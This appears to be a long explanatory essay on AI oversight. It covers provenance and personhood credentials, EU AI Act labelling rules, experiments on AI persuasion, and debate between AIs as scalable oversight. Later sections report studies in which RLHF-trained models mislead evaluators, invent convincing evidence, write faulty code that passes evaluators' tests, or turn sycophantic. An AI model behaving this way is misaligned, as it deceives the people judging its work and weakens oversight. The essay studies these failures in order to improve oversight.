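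In one possible design, the credential is a secret number on the person's phone. When the person joins a website, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name, and proves mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a genuine credential. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can spot a second account. Running a thousand accounts there would require credentials from a thousand people. The person's pseudonym is different on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link them.

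The credential scheme limits how many accounts one operator can run, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. A credential holder can paste in text from Claude, let an AI agent use the account, or rent the credential to somebody else. The scheme also omits the holder's name by design. The person who posed as Caroline Williams could have used a credential to prove to *Science* that a human was sending the emails, but the editors would have needed an identity check to find out whether that human was Williams.

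### Privacy and people without credentials

Provenance records can put people at risk. C2PA's example of a photograph's record includes the GPS location, which could endanger someone filming a protest or a source who let a reporter into their home. The specification strongly encourages software makers to let people control what goes into the record. Later editors can also remove some assertions, but the new record must list the removal. If each camera has its own certificate, removing the name and location may not be enough, because anyone could still link pictures from the same camera. Writing logs raise a similar problem, since they can preserve sentences the writer decided against.

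Requiring credentials is also hard on people who don't have them. Suppose 1,000 pictures of the flood reach a newsroom, 200 of them AI-made, and one in ten of the genuine ones comes from a signing camera. An editor who accepted only signed pictures would reject all 200 fakes, provided nobody had fooled a camera, but also 720 of the 800 real ones. About 78% of the unsigned pictures would be genuine, many of them from people with old phones or from places where nobody sells a signing camera. Credential requirements would also be hard on students who draft by hand or dictate, and on people who lack the documents that an issuer of personhood credentials might demand.

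Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University in Britain, told the *Washington Post* that the worst case would be a world where people distrust every picture until someone authenticates it. Newsrooms can avoid contributing to that if they count a valid signature in a picture's favour but still check unsigned pictures as they did before. For example, they can phone the photographer or compare the scene with other evidence.

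## What must be disclosed by law, and do labels help readers judge?

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark their output so that software can recognise it. It also requires some organisations that publish AI-made material to tell their audience, but a publisher can leave the label off a text that a person has reviewed. Experiments suggest that labels change how people feel about a text more than how well they judge it.

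### Who has to mark and who has to tell

The act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and a newspaper that drafts articles with Claude is a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company's employees are not separate deployers, and a platform that only carries other people's posts is not a deployer. The rules do not cover private, non-professional use.

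Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marking duty doesn't apply where the AI only helps with standard editing or leaves the substance of the input largely unchanged. Deployers who use AI to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits must tell those people. They must also disclose deepfakes and certain published texts.

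The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition excludes text, such as an invented quotation in an article. A separate rule requires deployers to label AI-written text that is published, aims to inform the public and concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. The rule covers a published AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

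Much of the work that overseers worry about is therefore outside the labelling rule. Student essays and internal company reports aren't published. The AI provider still has to mark the text, but a lecturer can't conclude anything from the lack of a label on an essay.

Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities. The Commission's interpretation of the article isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what it means.

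### What the Code of Practice adds

The law requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out concrete steps for meeting this requirement. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the law, and can expect more questions from regulators.

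For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories normally apply two layers of marking, a signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Texts of up to 200 tokens don't need one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The threshold is sensible because short texts hold little evidence, but it exempts most social media posts and replies, where one operator can run many accounts.

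Signatories must also offer a free way to check for their marks. On request, the user gets a signed result with a hash of the tested content and the time of the test. An editor could use this result to show a columnist which version the signatory had checked, though both would still have to trust the signatory's answer.

Signatories of the Code may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as news media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, while the technology remains unreliable. OpenAI signed the Code, but in October it announced access for a narrower group, institutions that study watermarks. OpenAI describes its approach as phased, so it may plan to widen access.

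The drafters decided in June that detectors that work without a mark were not mature enough to meet the law's requirements. That decision seems too cautious for prose written entirely by AI, given Pangram's results in the November test by Desai and colleagues. It is easier to defend for edited text.

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by November 18. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, though Article 50 still applies to any system they offer in the EU. Many of the deployers are advertising agencies and consultancies, and only a few are news outlets, among them the Lithuanian sites Delfi and 15min.

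### The December deadline

Providers of systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, gave them the extra time, according to the law firm Cooley. The extension covered only the marking duty. Deployers had to label deepfakes and public-interest text from August 2, including any text they had generated earlier but published after that date.

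Mistral published its text watermark on the day of the deadline. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that a ban also began that day on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover. Lawmakers evidently thought disclosure was no remedy for such images, since labelling one as fake does little for the person in it.

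The deadline passed on December 2, and as of December 5 it is too early to tell how strictly regulators will enforce it. Unless the law changes, the extra time is over for every provider, including those that have not signed the Code.

### When a reviewer replaces the label

A deployer doesn't have to label a public-interest text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The written standard is fairly high. The European Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. It isn't enough to correct the grammar, approve the text after a quick look or have another AI review it. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Readers must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact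 them.

Ricardo Hausmann's column for the *Financial Times* would almost certainly have qualified for the exemption, assuming the newspaper's editors gave it their usual checks. It carried a note about AI at the top because the newspaper's own rule required one. The story that *Science* bought from the false Caroline Williams would probably have qualified too, since a professional publication edited it and took responsibility for it. If both qualified, the law would not have required an AI label on either.

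There is a good argument for this exemption. If a competent editor has checked an AI translation and will answer for mistakes, a warning label may only make readers distrust sound work. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review AI text properly, and it shifts readers' attention from who wrote the text to who is responsible for it.

But outsiders can't easily tell whether a review took place. As Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that describes how they review text and who does it, but the Code does not require them to document each review. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg still advises companies to keep a record, because an undocumented review is hard to rely on if anyone asks about it.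 Without a record, a regulator looking into a suspicious article may have only the policy and an editor's claim that the review happened.

Honest reviewers can also miss errors. In the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators examined the substance of the answers and still accepted many false ones. A three-minute review of each answer would probably not satisfy the Commission, but an editor can do the real review that the exemption requires and still miss an error.

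Suppose 200 of 1,000 public-interest articles are AI-written. Editors have properly reviewed 150 of them, which need no label. Publishers correctly label 30 of the other 50 and illegally leave 20 unlabelled. Of the 970 unlabelled articles, 170 (17.5%) are AI-written. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about authorship from a missing label, since 20% of all the articles are AI-written. A missing label is more useful as evidence of review, because unreviewed AI articles make up 5% of all the articles but only about 2% of the unlabelled ones.

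### Oversight of high-risk systems is a separate duty

Article 14 of the act contains a duty called human oversight, which is easy to confuse with the review exemption. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

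A publisher can label the text instead of reviewing it. A university that uses AI to grade exams will not have that choice, because telling students that AI graded their exams doesn't replace an overseer who can judge whether a grade is correct and change it if it isn't.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved its start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it starts on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on how providers manage quality, had come out by the time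 of the update.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Barnes & Thornburg gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not have required a mark in any of the disputed newspaper columns.

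China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, go further than either. Providers must put hidden labels in the metadata of files and visible labels on content, including text, that could mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when content is or probably is AI-made. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve the marks they receive.

| | EU | California | China |
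|---|---|---|---|
| Must providers mark AI text? | Yes, invisibly | No | Yes, in file metadata and often visibly |
| Must publishers label AI text? | Only unreviewed text of public interest | No | Yes, users must declare AI content they post |
| Does human review remove the label? | Yes, for text | No text rule | No |

China's rules also have a gap. Users can ask a provider for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then keeps a record for at least six months.

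### What labels do to liking

The EU Code's drafters intend a label to tell people that a text is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. The Commission had designs for an EU icon tested in several countries, and people noticed and understood the versions with a word such as "modified" best. People must notice and understand a label for it to work, but these results don't show that anyone judges the labelled content better.

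Labels affect how much people like what they read. In *The Conversation* in 2025, the economist Martin Abel described an experiment in which about 650 people read the first half of a short story by ChatGPT. Half of them knew ChatGPT had written it, and the others believed a human had. Those who knew rated the story as more predictable and less authentic, but they were just as willing as the others to give up money or time to read the ending.

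The effect is stronger for personal messages. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, first released in 2025, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar gave 647 people the same messages with different information about how the sender had written them. Participants thought much worse of senders when told they had used AI. When AI wasn't mentioned, participants thought as well of the sender as when they were told a person had written the message, although 46% of them had recently used AI to write messages. Even when reminded that the sender might have used AI, they judged the sender too favourably.

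So only people who disclose their use of AI are penalised. Businesses also have a reason not to disclose. Uuk reports a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. A publisher that expects disclosure to drive readers away has a reason to review its AI text, or to claim that it did.

### What labels do to belief and accuracy

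*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate, with about a third of the effect of a label calling them false. But it did so whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI wrote them.

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally makes readers more suspicious without making them better judges. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and the label lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. If half the headlines are true, readers judge 65% of them correctly with or without the label. If 80% are true, which is more realistic for a decent newspaper, their accuracy falls from 68% to 62%.

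Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. Under Article 50, that assumption is now roughly right for public-interest text, because publishers don't have to label reviewed work. EU labels might therefore be more informative than the ones in the experiment if unreviewed articles contain more errors, which would have to be tested. If a publisher voluntarily labels reviewed work too, readers can't use its labels to tell which articles were reviewed.

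Labels may have even less effect when the text makes a complete argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policy proposals. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

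The two results on perceived accuracy seem to conflict. One plausible explanation is that a headline gives readers little to judge by except its source, while a full message gives them reasons to weigh. If so, ignoring the label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it, but readers may be just as open to bad arguments as to good ones.

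Warning viewers that a video is fake doesn't fully cancel its effect on them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fake videos in which, for example, someone confessed to a crime. Many viewers still used the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who had read the warning and believed it. A deepfake label that meets every requirement of Article 50 could therefore still leave viewers influenced by the video.

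### Unlabelled fakes and real evidence

Labelling some items can also change how people see the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checkers' warning, participants rated the headlines without one as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Adding a "verified" label to some of the true headlines removed the effect, probably because a missing label no longer looked like approval.

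Those warnings were about falsehood, so the result may not carry over fully to AI labels. The risk remains, though, because many AI texts can legally go unlabelled and others come from people who ignore the law. Readers who take a missing label to mean that a person wrote the article will often be wrong. Pennycook's remedy suggests adding a positive statement, for example that a named editor checked the facts. Publishers who use the exemption must already publish contact details for the responsible person or organisation, but they can put these in a website's terms and conditions, where few readers will look.

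The opposite error is dismissing real evidence as fake. Legal scholars call the benefit a guilty person gains from this the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five experiments on it with over 15,000 American adults. Politicians won back some support by claiming that a true report of a scandal was misinformation. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so the tactic may now work better against video.

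None of these experiments tested whether labelling laws increase the liar's dividend. The laws could do so if a journalist used AI to enhance the picture in a genuine recording, and the recording carried an AI mark because the change went beyond standard editing. A politician could then cite the mark as proof that the event was faked. To rebut this claim, the journalist would need the original file or an eyewitness.

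## Does persuasive AI mislead people who judge it alone?

When a judge hears only one AI speaker and has to decide alone whether it is right, persuasiveness is how far the judge moves towards the speaker's position, and accuracy is how often the judge ends up right. In written conversation, language models now persuade people better than expert humans do. People who hear only the model's side become more accurate when it argues for the truth and less accurate when it doesn't, and they are bad at telling the two cases apart.

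### Persuasion can rise while accuracy falls

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and rewarded them for right answers. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

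| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the persuader | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Answers that were right | 70.2% | 68.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but the people it talked to did slightly worse on the quiz. That gap is small enough that it could be chance, and the second row averages the results for true and false arguments, which had large effects in opposite directions. People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

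(With only two answers, following a truthful persuader means being right, so the paper's figures for following and for accuracy ought to agree, and they don't quite. Accuracy worked out from the first set would be 74.9% with human persuaders and 71.5% with Claude, so it falls either way.)

Whether a persuasive speaker helps therefore depends on how often it is right. If Claude argued for the right answer a share q of the time, and its effect on people stayed the same, their accuracy in per cent would be

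82.4q + 55.1(1 − q)

This beats working alone once q is above about 55%. When q is 90%, people would get 79.7% right, which is a clear improvement, but they would get 90% right if they agreed with Claude every time.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because some quiz takers grew warier and stopped following its false arguments. But half of the arguments in this quiz were false, so people had many chances to catch one. They would have far fewer with a model that is wrong one time in twenty. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 did significantly better than the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

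### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers can check the claims a speaker makes about a political issue, but they have no correct answer against which to check the listener's conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it, and a control group had no such conversation. The researchers then had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

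Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

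Training aimed directly at persuasion could have a larger effect. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each candidate reply would shift the listener's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

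| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use made-up facts (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Telling Llama to make things up led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. This suggests the falsehoods are a by-product. Models persuade by filling a conversation with claims, and when they make more claims, more are wrong.

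Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A listener would then hear about 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7, and about 6.6 false ones instead of 0.9. It isn't obvious whether that would leave anyone better informed.

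### Experts lose to the models too

Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The human persuaders were also often weak, since many studies used ordinary crowd workers with little reason to try hard.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. To favour the humans, they had the debaters choose the issues, research them for about eight hours on average and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did worse than the debaters. In a separate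 test with real donations to Save the Children, Claude's increase over a control group was more than three times the canvassers' increase.

Most of the models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. Models limited to human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded in the quiz because it used words that express total certainty, such as "definitely". That may matter in short chats, but it doesn't explain the newer result, in which the models used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

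The listeners' inability to spot false claims is more worrying for oversight than the models' victory. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims correlated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot just as strongly as accurate claims did. These correlations don't prove that each false claim had the same effect as a true one, but they give no sign that listeners were discounting false claims.

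After five to ten months, the models' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' was no longer detectable. This decline is more reassuring for elections than for oversight, because an editor or rater usually has to decide the same day. Limiting how much a model may write might help such a judge more. Labelling the argument as AI-written probably wouldn't, because labels did little to change the effect of the policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested.

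### Training that rewards looking right

In those experiments, somebody told the model to persuade. RLHF can also push a model towards persuasion without anyone asking for it, because human raters reward answers that look right. Suppose raters approve 50% of plainly written answers and 70% of well-argued ones, whether or not the answers are right. A model would then gain 20 points of approval by learning to argue well, but none by learning to be right.

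The best-known demonstration is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who tried two reward models on the reading questions. One was trained to imitate judgements on that task, and the other was trained on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
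| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points with the general reward.

On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument where the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. In programming, evaluators mostly checked code with a few simple tests, and training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Its code was also harder to read, so people relied on testing even more.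 Rewarding correctness instead improved the model and made it mislead people far less.

This evidence is weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task were not given the story in question. The language model was given only its opening, which in roughly 87% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. Training could therefore teach these models little beyond what sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

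They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Cut-off text was also a smaller problem in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the prompts. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't read everything either. I think the results support a narrower claim than the paper's title.

In this case, the model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLHF under those conditions produced answers that fooled people. It is still unclear how much this happens when a model has what it needs to answer correctly.

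Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, and note that companies have encountered it when training on user feedback. One public case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet and got an admiring reply. In experiments for *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

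### Looking it up doesn't always help

An obvious remedy is to let judges check the answer for themselves. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also got research suggestions written by GPT-4.

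GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After doing research, participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer still rose after they researched it. Research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Participants commonly explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

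Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That is probably part of the cause, but even an unbiased judge would show some of the same pattern. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five, a judge who finds no contradiction should raise their estimate to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. Non-experts in surgery or evidence law will miss most errors, and each time they do, they will become more confident in a wrong answer.

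The same paper also casts doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the factual questions and found that people did best when they didn't question the model at all. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and deferring when you don't. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a two-choice test and guesses the rest, scoring 70% on average. If they instead defer on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and overall, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes. The gain over the model alone disappears when the questions are so hard that the person knows none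 of the answers, which is when oversight matters most.

### Informing or misleading?

People are better off when a model changes their minds with good evidence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A fair assessment also compares models with whatever would have persuaded people otherwise. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

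The quiz data give some support to this reply. Only 29.8% of solo answers were wrong, so a truthful persuader had fewer answers to change than a deceptive one. Claude's true arguments corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8), while its false arguments spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). True arguments therefore succeeded at roughly twice the rate of false ones. That advantage is useful, but a judge who loses about a fifth of their right answers to false arguments is not a reliable check.

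A model might also argue less well for claims it doesn't believe, which would give judges some protection against deliberate deception. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, even when they reworded the question. The models won more often when arguing for their own answers, both against an opponent and alone.

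But no humans took part in the study. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the speakers' views, they would have won more often when defending their own beliefs, even without arguing any better. A second AI judge, GPT-5-chat, rated the arguments that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The questions also had no right answers, so the study couldn't test whether the truth won. A model that believes something false would have the same advantage as one that believes something true.

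An experiment can tell informing from misleading only by comparing what listeners believe afterwards with a known answer. Checking each of the speaker's claims isn't enough, because a speaker can mislead with true statements by leaving out the ones that matter. Researchers could keep the number of claims fixed and vary how many are true. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, listeners are responding to the number of claims rather than their truth. Researchers could also correct the false claims afterwards and see whether listeners change their minds back. If most do, it was the false claims that had persuaded them.

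Researchers can run such tests only on questions they already know the answers to. An overseer of advanced AI will often face questions nobody knows the answer to, and would have to hope that judges behave the same way on those.

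## How is debate between AIs meant to help a weaker judge?

In most of the persuasion experiments, people heard from one speaker and rarely noticed its false claims. Debate adds a second AI that is rewarded for pointing out the first one's false claims. As in other forms of scalable oversight, the judge knows that AIs produced the work and only has to decide which side is right.

### The rules of the game

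*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If both could win, they could agree on a lie and share the reward.

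"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither can change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is a tree of every possible argument and reply, and the debate follows only one branch. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the side that wins on that branch is the side that would win if the judge could examine the whole tree. In the same way, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching one game.

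Unlike in a school debate, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. A debater also loses if its argument has one flaw it can't answer, however good its other points were. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

### One false step in a long calculation

Suppose Alice adds up 1,024 invoices and reports a total that is €100 too high. Her running total before invoice 613 was €301,500 and the invoice was for €240, but she wrote €301,840 instead of €301,740. All her other additions are correct, so a judge who checked ten lines at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the error. Bob has checked every line and names line 613. The judge reads three numbers, does one addition and rules for Bob. If Alice had made no mistake, any line Bob named would have been correct and he would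 have lost.

The debaters can also do this without writing out every line. Alice gives one subtotal for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong. Bob names a wrong one, Alice splits that group in two, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single invoice. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ numbers up to 100 bits long, but 100 halvings narrow the dispute to one, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

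Debates about practical work could narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a hypothetical example in which one AI defends a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the defender traces through the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

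### What debate can decide in theory

A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in a class called P. With one AI that supplies an answer to check, the judge can decide the class NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. An opponent adds another layer. If q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict, Alice has a winning argument when

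∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice can say something that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. Further rounds add more layers of statement and reply. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

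Older results let a judge check a single powerful AI on the same class of problems as debate, provided the problems are precisely defined. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that those results no longer hold when some steps depend on human judgements that nobody can write as a formula. A judge can still check efficiently if two AIs compete.

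The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Real debates depend on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues state openly. A liar has to stay consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and a single contradiction is enough to refute the lie. The researchers treat this premise as something to test, and their own experiment was small. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. From six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of digits. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar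 had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could keep changing its answer. However, neither player could lie about a pixel, which makes the game easier for the honest side than a debate in words.

People may also reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they already believe, or fail to follow the argument. And debate trains models to persuade people, which seems risky because the more persuasive models in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tended to be less accurate. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael answered that we have to rely on the other debater to point out lies and manipulation. That works only if the judge acts on the warning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong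 answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

### Wrong arguments with no findable mistake

Bob could name line 613 because he could check every line. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, in which the opponent often couldn't do that. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where.

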